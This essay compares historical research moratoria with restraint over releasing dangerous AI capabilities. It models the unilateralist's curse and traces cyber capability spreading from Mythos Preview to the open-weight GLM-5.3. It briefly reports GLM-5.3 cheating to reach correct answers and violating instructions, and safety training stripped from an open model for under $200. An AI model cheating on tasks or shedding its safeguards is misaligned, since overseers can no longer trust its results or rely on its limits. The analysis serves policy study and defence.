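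In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the splicing method, so the people best placed to break the moratorium had agreed to it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it even though many scientists had protested.

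The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The meeting influenced the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). The NIH issued the guidelines in 1976 as a condition of its grants, which left private companies free to ignore them. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

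Berg's group had made compliance easy. They asked for a halt to a short list of experiments and announced a conference to decide what came next. A scientist who complied lost months of work on one project but could continue with others.

Nuclear testing had even fewer participants, since only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons by early 1958. At the end of March, days after completing its largest test series yet, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping. According to the National Security Archive, this put great political pressure on Washington, where President Eisenhower's science advisers were working out how to verify a ban. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from the start of negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not resume. American crews then hurried through a test series that ended on 30 October, the day before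 the talks opened.

The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November 1958. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) protested that the tests had taken place during the negotiations, but he kept the American suspension in place. Each side could respond to a breach only by resuming its own tests. By the end of 1959 the two countries' experts were quarrelling over the technical evidence, and Eisenhower let the formal commitment expire. He declared the United States free to test again but promised to announce any resumption in advance. France, which had made no commitment to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

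The informal halt lasted until the end of August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It tested on 1 September and by the end of October had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, so it must have been preparing during the halt. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks, but was not ready to start a large series of atmospheric tests until the following April. A country that had observed the halt in good faith was therefore at a disadvantage when it ended.

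Negotiations led to a 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each side could detect from outside the other's territory with its own instruments. Underground tests stayed legal. They were harder to tell from earthquakes, and verifying a ban on them would have required inspectors. The United States began a separate moratorium on underground tests in 1992, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. In *The Test Ban Challenge*, Burr (2010) noted that ratifying the treaty would confirm the moratorium, which was still in force at the time.

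The US government had more control over gain-of-function research because it paid for much of the work. In this research, scientists change a pathogen in ways that make it more infectious or harmful, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding new projects of this kind on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had a procedure for reviewing such grants, and only a handful of projects went through that review.

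Officials still had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH ruled that the pause did not cover some bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, which the agency funded through an American non-profit. Critics have disputed that ruling since the Covid-19 pandemic.

A stricter American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous. The deadline passed in September with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

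The new United States Government (2026) policy bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or a vaccine less effective. An independent body reviews borderline projects, normally within 90 days. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review, so it has lasted far longer than the 120 days originally allowed.

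The policy also reaches some work that the government doesn't pay for. An institution that receives federal life-science money must report its privately funded dangerous research every year, and it can lose up to five years of federal funding for a violation. A company that takes no federal money faces only a warning that grants and contracts may be harder to get later. According to a footnote, stopping everyone would require new legislation. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complains that the categories are too broad and will impede the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Berg's group avoided that complaint by naming particular experiments, but a short list goes out of date, and the government says it deliberately moved away from lists.

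### When the means had spread

By 2012 many laboratories around the world could modify influenza viruses. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board wanted journals to leave out the details of this work. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals.

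The pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over for countries that had settled their rules, while researchers with American funding waited for new US guidance. The pause gave governments time to write that guidance, but it did not keep the method secret, because the advisory board reversed its position and both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he published. This was an early use of export control law to restrict scientific knowledge, and the US Commerce Department later applied the same kind of law to Anthropic's models.

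Heritable genome editing changes a person's DNA in a way their children can inherit. Restraint over its use relied at first on professional opinion. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to proceed until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. But any scientist with access to a fertility clinic could buy the tools. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whom he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019.

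Other scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies. A court in Shenzhen found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. In March 2019 a group of prominent scientists proposed that governments declare a moratorium of perhaps five years on creating gene-edited children, but no treaty followed.

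The United States had found a more effective method before the births in China. Since late 2015 Congress has used a clause in the annual budget, which it must renew each year, to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of heritable editing. A drug trial can normally begin if the agency does not respond to the application, so Congress also specified that the agency must treat applications for heritable editing as never received. By 2025 nobody had confirmed another such birth, but some American start-ups were raising money to edit embryos, and three gene-therapy organisations had called for a ten-year moratorium.

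Diplomats set the restrictions on geoengineering, which is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. In 2010 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small, controlled studies. The convention later had 196 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, but the United States is not one of them. The 2010 text only "invites" governments to follow this guidance, so it carries no penalty. Less than two years after the agreement, a company scattered about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off Canada to feed plankton.

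In 2022 Luke Iseman, founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, released two balloons in Mexico without asking anyone's permission. They carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms sunlight-reflecting particles. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent, and the company moved its launches to Nevada. It funds them by selling "cooling credits" to the public. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities in 2025.

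A research group at Harvard had taken the opposite approach. It planned a balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 to test equipment without releasing any particles, and appointed an advisory committee. After environmental groups and representatives of the indigenous Saami people objected, the committee recommended waiting, and Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on norms, because the objections stopped a group that was willing to listen while a founder who didn't ask carried on. Many people could break the norm by releasing a few grams of sulphur dioxide, but that amount cannot measurably cool the planet. A programme large enough to do so would need a fleet of aircraft, which few could assemble and governments could hardly overlook.

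The convention's members have been more permissive about gene drives. A gene drive passes a chosen gene to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half, so a small release of mosquitoes could alter or wipe out a wild population. Campaigners asked for a moratorium in 2016, but governments only noted that an earlier call for precaution "can also apply" to some organisms with gene drives, as quoted by the ETC Group (2016), one of the campaigning organisations. In 2018 governments added that countries should consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment and, where appropriate, with the consent of the communities affected.

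Later decisions kept to that approach. Governments welcomed voluntary guidance on risk assessment in 2024, according to Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops gene drives against mosquitoes. In August 2026 their negotiators still disagreed widely on synthetic biology in general, and Third World Network described the draft decision as "heavily bracketed", meaning that much of its wording was not yet agreed. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that the convention's October conference in Yerevan adopted decisions on both synthetic biology and risk assessment. Conservationists are also divided. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature rejected a "precautionary pause" on releasing engineered organisms by a single vote, then adopted case-by-case evaluation with 88% in favour, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic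 Biology*.

Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild. The treaty language probably explains only a little of this, because few research groups are involved, their organisms are still in development, and they need the host country's permission. Burkina Faso showed how much that permission matters when it suspended all of Target Malaria's activities in August 2025, shortly after the consortium released modified mosquitoes that did not even contain a gene drive.

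### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life on Earth uses almost only one form of each. Chemists can make the opposite forms, but nobody has built a living cell from them. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) warns that bacteria built this way, called mirror bacteria, might evade immune systems, predators and most medicines, which are adapted to normal molecules, and spread irreversibly.

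In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Several had regarded creating such organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that the capability was at least a decade away and, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports, believed that nobody was actively trying to build mirror bacteria. Their appeal therefore came at a much earlier stage of research than that of Berg and his colleagues, who wrote theirs when requests for plasmids were already arriving.

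Funders have responded quickly. ECOticias reports that the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy will not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and that a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 includes mirror organisms in its funding ban. The Carnegie Endowment suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare for regulation. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends working on legislation and treaties in parallel with the voluntary measures because they take so long.

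Scientists disagree more about where restrictions should begin. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) distinguishes them from mirror cells that can reproduce. But methods for making larger and more complex mirror molecules also make a mirror cell easier to build. If governments prohibit only the finished cell, a future laboratory may be just one step from building it, but stopping the work much earlier may block medicines to prevent something that nobody currently wants to make. *Mirror Life* (2025) cites a *Nature* commentary in which Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image molecules, discusses whether research like his should stop.

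Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, observes that prevention is proving difficult despite broad agreement. So far, almost nobody has had to give anything up to comply. The agreement will be tested only when a laboratory could build a mirror cell and has a reason to try.

### Why researchers register

The most successful research registry outside AI succeeded because of journal editors. The United States opened a public register of clinical trials in 2000, partly because drug companies could run several trials and publish only those with favourable results. Many companies ignored it. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would not publish unregistered trials. The first deadlines fell in mid-2005, and between May and October of that year the number of trials on the register rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

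Leading medical journals would not publish unregistered trials, so a company could still run one but could not use those journals to persuade doctors of the result. The editors did not have to search for hidden trials, because researchers submitted their papers to them. The journals' rule had less effect on what happened after registration. A 2007 American law requires the results of many trials to be posted on the register, with large fines possible for failing to do so. But DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials with results due had posted them on time. The authorities had rarely imposed the fines.

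He Jiankui's case shows the limits of a registry when researchers can proceed without its approval. He entered his trial in a Chinese register on 8 November 2018, months after implanting the edited embryos. The entry did help expose him, because a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found it and broke the story later that month. The World Health Organization set up a genome-editing registry in 2019, but it draws on existing registers of clinical trials, so it omits any trial that a doctor conceals from them. An honest doctor gains little from being listed beyond some credibility.

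The US National Academies proposed a public registry for solar geoengineering in 2021, along with a code of conduct, permits for outdoor experiments, and $100 million to $200 million for research over five years. Funders could have required researchers to register before receiving money. That would have had little effect on Make Sunsets, which doesn't need grants or journals. The company has filed reports under a 1971 American law on weather modification, which sets a fine of up to $10,000 for failing to notify the government. The law makes the launches visible but doesn't let officials block them by refusing a report.

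The developer of Heron is more like Make Sunsets than a university because it can publish on its own website and pay for its own research. A registry would therefore have to control access to something the developer needs, such as chips, app stores or large corporate customers.

### Where restraint held

| Case | Who could act alone | Who could respond to a breach | How long the restraint held | Known breach |
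|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small group of laboratories | Other scientists and funders | Seven months, until a planned replacement | None |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three governments, then France | The rival governments, by testing | Almost three years | Two Soviet tests at the start; resumption in 1961 |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | Influenza laboratories | Other scientists and funders | One year | None |
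| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Researchers with other money | US funding agencies | Just over three years | Disputed |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Scientists with access to a fertility clinic | National courts and regulators | Three years | He Jiankui |
| Geoengineering, 2010 | Almost anyone on a small scale | National governments | Less than two years | Iron in the Pacific; Make Sunsets |

Restraint held best when the people able to do the work were few, knew each other and had agreed to the halt themselves. It helped if the halt covered a narrow set of experiments and people were already preparing what would replace it. The nuclear powers were the smallest group, but they had not agreed on what would end their halt or what would happen if talks stalled. Among larger groups, restraint depended more on an outside body that could withhold something they needed. The American budget clause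 and the journals' rule are good examples because neither requires an inspector to find offenders.

Restraint sometimes survived a breach. After He Jiankui produced two gene-edited babies, he went to prison, China tightened its law, and other researchers did not follow him. Restraint could survive because the edited babies could not spread. A single release of mirror bacteria might defeat the whole effort, so one breach in several years would be much less reassuring there.

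The evidence for these lessons is weak. People remember the moratoria that scientists later celebrated, while ignored appeals for restraint have left fewer traces. The cases also differ in many ways. The recombinant DNA halt involved few laboratories, but it was also short, imposed little burden and was led by the field's most respected members, and one case is not enough to tell which of these mattered. Some activities might not have happened even without a moratorium. Few parents want an edited embryo when ordinary screening avoids most of the same diseases, so such births may be rare more because of low demand than because of calls for restraint.

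There are too few cases to estimate a success rate. Even if three moratoria drawn at random had all held, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. These cases are not a random sample, and one of the three moratoria with the fewest actors ended with a 50-megaton nuclear test.

AI also differs from all of these cases in how much money is at stake. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of experiments, and the influenza researchers gave up a year of one line of work. Neither group had promised investors hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing, or faced a competitor who would take their customers during the pause. The nuclear powers did face serious rivals, and of these halts, only theirs ended in a sudden race.

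## When any one developer can release the capability

Restraint among AI developers can fail even if none of them is reckless or worried about a rival. Suppose ten companies could each release a model with the same dangerous capability as Heron. The public gets the capability as soon as one of them decides that release would do more good than harm, and the other nine can't take it back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and shows that it makes a harmful release much more likely than the quality of each company's judgement would suggest.

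### One optimist is enough

In their model, a release has a true value V for society, which is negative if the release does net harm. No developer knows V. Each one forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and releases if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, a developer mistakes a harmful release for a good one with probability

p = 1 − F(−V)

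A developer correctly holds back with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N developers hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them releases is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing a harmful capability, the chance that at least one does so is 40% with ten developers and 64% with twenty. The risk rises even if no developer's judgement gets worse, because the highest estimate of the release's value decides the outcome, and the highest of twenty estimates tends to be further above the truth than the highest of ten. To keep the total risk for ten developers at 5%, each could make the mistake only about 0.5% of the time.

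Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have overpaid, since all the other bidders valued the item at less.

One developer's caution can still be worthwhile despite the curse. In the earlier break-even example, testing Heron was worthwhile as long as the chance of a rival releasing the same dangerous capability stayed below about 55%. With nine rivals who each err 5% of the time, that chance is 37%, and it would take 16 such rivals to push it above 55%.

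### Sharing evidence, raising the bar, or voting

Developers could share their evidence before deciding whether to release. Bostrom and colleagues think this helps, but sharing takes time, and a developer may not know who else has the capability. Sharing can also be dangerous, because a company that circulates a working attack to convince its competitors has already released part of what it was worried about. Some disagreement would probably remain even after every developer had seen all the evidence.

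A developer can also raise its own bar for release without consulting the others. It assumes that it is the most optimistic of the group, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case, and asks whether release still looks good. The paper calculates this bar for a case where the true values of possible releases vary as much as the developers' errors do. With two developers, each should require an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and with four, each should require one above 1. If Heron's developer put the value of release at 0.8, it should launch if it were alone but hold back if three others could launch too. This method works only if developers know roughly how many others there are and the others are equally careful.

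The third remedy is to defer to a group decision, whatever one privately believes. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person in the group decide, reduces the risk from 40% to that person's own 5%. Under a majority vote with ten developers and independent errors, six or more would wrongly favour a harmful release only about three times in a million. A developer that can't arrange a vote can still ask itself how one would turn out.

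Existing laws can also determine who decides whether to release a capability, but only within one country. If every developer obeys its own government, the most permissive government decides for all the others.

It is hard to decide who should vote. If only those able to release the capability take part, the vote excludes companies that thought it too dangerous to build, which biases the result towards release. It also excludes the hospitals and water companies that would face the attacks. A developer that intends to ignore the result if it loses should perhaps not have a vote.

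### Shared mistakes and vetoes

The formula assumes independent errors, but AI developers use similar training methods and many of the same tests. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 5% however many developers there were. Suppose instead that half of each developer's 5% comes from a shared mistake. The chance that at least one of the ten releases the capability is then about 25%, compared with 40% if the errors are independent. But a majority vote, the best remedy for the curse, would go wrong about 2.5% of the time, thousands of times as often as with independent errors.

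Requiring unanimous consent creates the opposite problem. If all ten must approve a release and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a good release for a harmful one, at least one of them will wrongly block a good release 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An approval system for AI could have the same flaw. If an auditor, an intelligence agency and a foreign regulator each had a veto and the same 5% error rate, they would block about 14% of good releases. A single authority or a majority rule avoids both problems if everyone obeys it.

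Another objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Under a rule of deferring to the group, he might have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the historical record as a reason to welcome people who act alone. In their 2016 paper, Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by noting that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right, and that past societies were probably too deferential for other reasons. A good average record is also of limited reassurance if one mistake could be catastrophic.

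The assumption of good intentions is more doubtful for companies than for whistleblowers. A developer that earns money or prestige from releasing a capability will require less evidence that the release is safe. It is then more likely to err than a developer in the theoretical model, and more evidence or a better argument may not change its mind.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

If several developers can reach a capability, restricting one model works only until somebody else releases an equivalent. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that defenders could patch important software first, and thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #2*, considered every alternative much worse. Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models of this class within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep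 told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits.

The next month, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, gave selected security partners access, and used the time to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. It published anyway, arguing that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces.

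GLM-5.3 appears to have come close to Mythos Preview on at least one important test. On ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). These results come from Anthropic. Its *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do, but accepts that defenders can benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own caution was justified, so outside tests matter.

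CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a September assessment. The centre had evidently kept publishing about Chinese models despite the White House's June instruction to stop. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular saw some successful multistage attacks but found that the model violated instructions.

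Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more cautious assessment. On its index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3, released in August, matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That puts it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The restriction may therefore have lasted less than five months for writing browser exploits and longer for cyber skills as a whole.

### Measuring the lag

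Researchers usually measure how far open models trail by finding the earliest closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for 70 separate tasks, some of which would need an expert with ten years' experience, and for attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on the separate tasks and almost seven on the networks.

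| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, 2025 | Cyber | Models released from January to September | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

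The figures do not show a steady trend. UK AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks was shrinking, while Epoch found that the general gap had grown slightly. CAISI agreed with UK AISI that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of a model from February 2026, but judged its overall ability to be equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a general lag of six months, two months more than Epoch's average.

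Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. UK AISI did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. Developers can also train towards public tests, which makes a model look closer to the frontier than it is. UK AISI's test networks had no active defenders, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

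A lag is also a poor guide to how far ahead the newest closed model is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, while Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of both. If the best closed model improves sharply, open models can match its predecessor after the usual lag and still be much weaker than the current one. For defenders, how soon attackers will have a particular ability matters more than how far open models are behind the frontier.

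Each new company near the frontier probably shortens the delay a restriction can achieve. Suppose each rival takes 12 months on average to reach Heron's ability and is equally likely to succeed in any given month. The first of N independent rivals then succeeds after about 12 ÷ N months, which is a year with one rival, four months with three, and two months with six. These figures are only a rough guide because real rivals learn from one another, and some would keep the result private.

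### How a capability spreads

The most direct route is for another company to develop the capability itself. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. That same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multistage attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

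Developers do not always need a huge new training run to reach a capability independently. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from later training. A regulator watching only for new pre-training runs would have missed the change. The card also reports that cyber ability developed faster than expected, but Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so the gain was not purely accidental.

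Parts of a restricted capability may already be available in other models. In April, the security company AISLE gave eight models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight spotted it, including a small open model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The results varied much more on a second flaw. AISLE had also told the models where to look, and finding the right place is a large part of the work in a program with millions of lines. The test shows that other models had some of the skills of the withheld Mythos Preview, but it is poor evidence that the small models could have replaced it.

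Open weights are the second route, and the one that spreads a capability fastest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 in computing costs. Pre-release tests may therefore be a poor guide to the versions people use. Open models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open.

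Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is harder to observe. It works best when the stronger model answers freely. CAISI found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was ahead of GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse many cyber requests, which leaves few useful answers to train on. If so, refusals and limited release would slow distillation as well as direct misuse, though they would not affect a rival's own training.

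Theft could be the quickest way for the capability to spread, because a thief who copies the weights gets the complete model without waiting for another developer to catch up. A careful thief would also keep the theft secret, so defenders might plan for a four-month lead that had already ended.

### Denial, adaptation and resilience

Experts disagree about how governments should use a short lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for denying dangerous capabilities to terrorists and other rogue actors. They want governments to track advanced chips and protect model weights much as they guard the materials for nuclear and biological weapons. Their case is strongest where attack is much easier than defence. A new pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine, so even a society with warning might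 be unable to protect itself in time.

The nuclear comparison is weak because enriched uranium stays difficult to make, while a given AI capability gets cheaper every year. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues against nonproliferation on these grounds in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). As costs fall, a government trying to stop the spread would have to supervise more and more ordinary computing. She proposes using the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare.

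*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes how that preparation could avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against AI-assisted extortion of hospitals, for example, police could pursue the gangs, and hospitals could patch their systems and keep good backups so they can recover without paying. None of these measures requires knowing which model the gangs used.

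In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience over nonproliferation, which they consider hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power in a few companies. That concentration is itself a risk, because a flaw in one widely used model can affect everyone at once. They also think the model is often the wrong place to stop misuse. A model asked to write a marketing email can't easily tell that the sender is a fraudster, while an email provider can examine the sender, the links and the pattern of messages.

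In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's investigators, so they used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

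Papadatos's point shows that resilience can achieve only so much quickly, but it doesn't justify permanent denial, since the hospital will face better-equipped attackers sooner or later. For cyberattacks, Toner's approach fits the evidence best, because restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders some months they could use. In biology, a few months would change little, because vaccines, ventilation and disease surveillance take years to build. The case for keeping a dangerous biological capability closed for as long as possible is therefore considerably stronger.

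### What defenders can patch in four months

Suppose Heron goes only to defenders for four months, and they report 1,000 serious flaws on the first day. The programmers who maintain the software fix 50 a week. Once a fix is out, half of the computers that still lack it install it every 30 days. The share of computers protected after a days is then

1 − 2^(−a/30)

In 120 days, the maintainers fix 857 flaws. The earliest fixes have reached 94% of computers and the latest almost none, and the average fix has reached 66%. The other 143 flaws have no fix, so across all 1,000 flaws, users have closed 57% of the openings an attacker could have used.

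| Lead and conditions | Flaws fixed | Openings closed |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 429 | 20% |
| Four months | 857 | 57% |
| Seven months | 1,000 | 94% |
| Four months, with 100 fixes a week | 1,000 | 84% |
| Four months, with installation twice as fast | 857 | 70% |

Cutting the lead from four months to two removes almost two-thirds of the benefit, because most fixes have had little time to spread. Doubling the maintainers' output gives most of the benefit that three extra months would.

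The real task is larger than the one in this example. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Fixing 10,000 in four months would take about 580 fixes a week across all the affected projects. The example also assumes that every computer eventually gets the fix. If a tenth of them never update, which is plausible for old routers and medical devices, at most 90% of the openings can be closed, however long the lead lasts.

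A fix can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. It did this before users received the updates, because the fixes were already visible in public code. Once attackers have such a model, a slow update can briefly leave users less safe than no update, so software makers need to shorten the gap between writing a fix and delivering it.

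Defenders keep some of their advantage after the lead ends because they can also use the open model. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But a small hospital or water company needs staff to act on the results. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators have proposed raising CISA's budget by about $77 million, or about 3%, from 2026 to 2027. At least $5 million of the 2027 budget would pay for AI-assisted security testing of civilian agencies.

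### Control points outside the developer

Governments can also restrict what developers and attackers need from other companies, most clearly advanced chips. Export controls can delay a competitor's next model and limit how many copies it can run at once. They do much less to stop people who use a finished model, since a single attack needs little computing. An attacker needs only a good home computer once a model small enough for a consumer graphics card matches a frontier model's performance, which Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 happens within a year or less.

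Cloud providers can more easily notice someone renting a very large number of chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that they verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models with potentially dangerous abilities. A provider can refuse such a customer, but it often can't see what a customer is computing, and a developer with its own data centre doesn't need a provider.

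Model hosts such as Hugging Face could require test results before accepting a file from a model above a capability threshold. This would catch careless uploads and delay the spread of others. It would do little to stop a developer like Z.ai from publishing the file on its own site or through a host in another country.

American policy has so far paid little attention to capabilities released through open models. The White House's unpublished review framework reportedly does not cover them, according to The Next Web. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials largely left out smaller and open-source developers when they previewed the framework to companies. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. That could protect agencies from hidden faults in those models, but attackers would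 still have the models, and agencies would lose a tool that has already helped one company investigate a breach.

DNA synthesis offers a different kind of control point. Someone who wants to build a virus from a computer file needs physical DNA, and most people buy it from specialised companies. Many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work regardless of which model gave the advice, even if it was stolen or modified. Cyberattacks have no close equivalent, because an attacker can write and send code without ordering anything.

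Screening has to keep up with AI too. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. Before publishing, the team worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of the redesigned versions, though not all. They used the time when few people knew about the flaw to improve defenses, much as Toner recommends.

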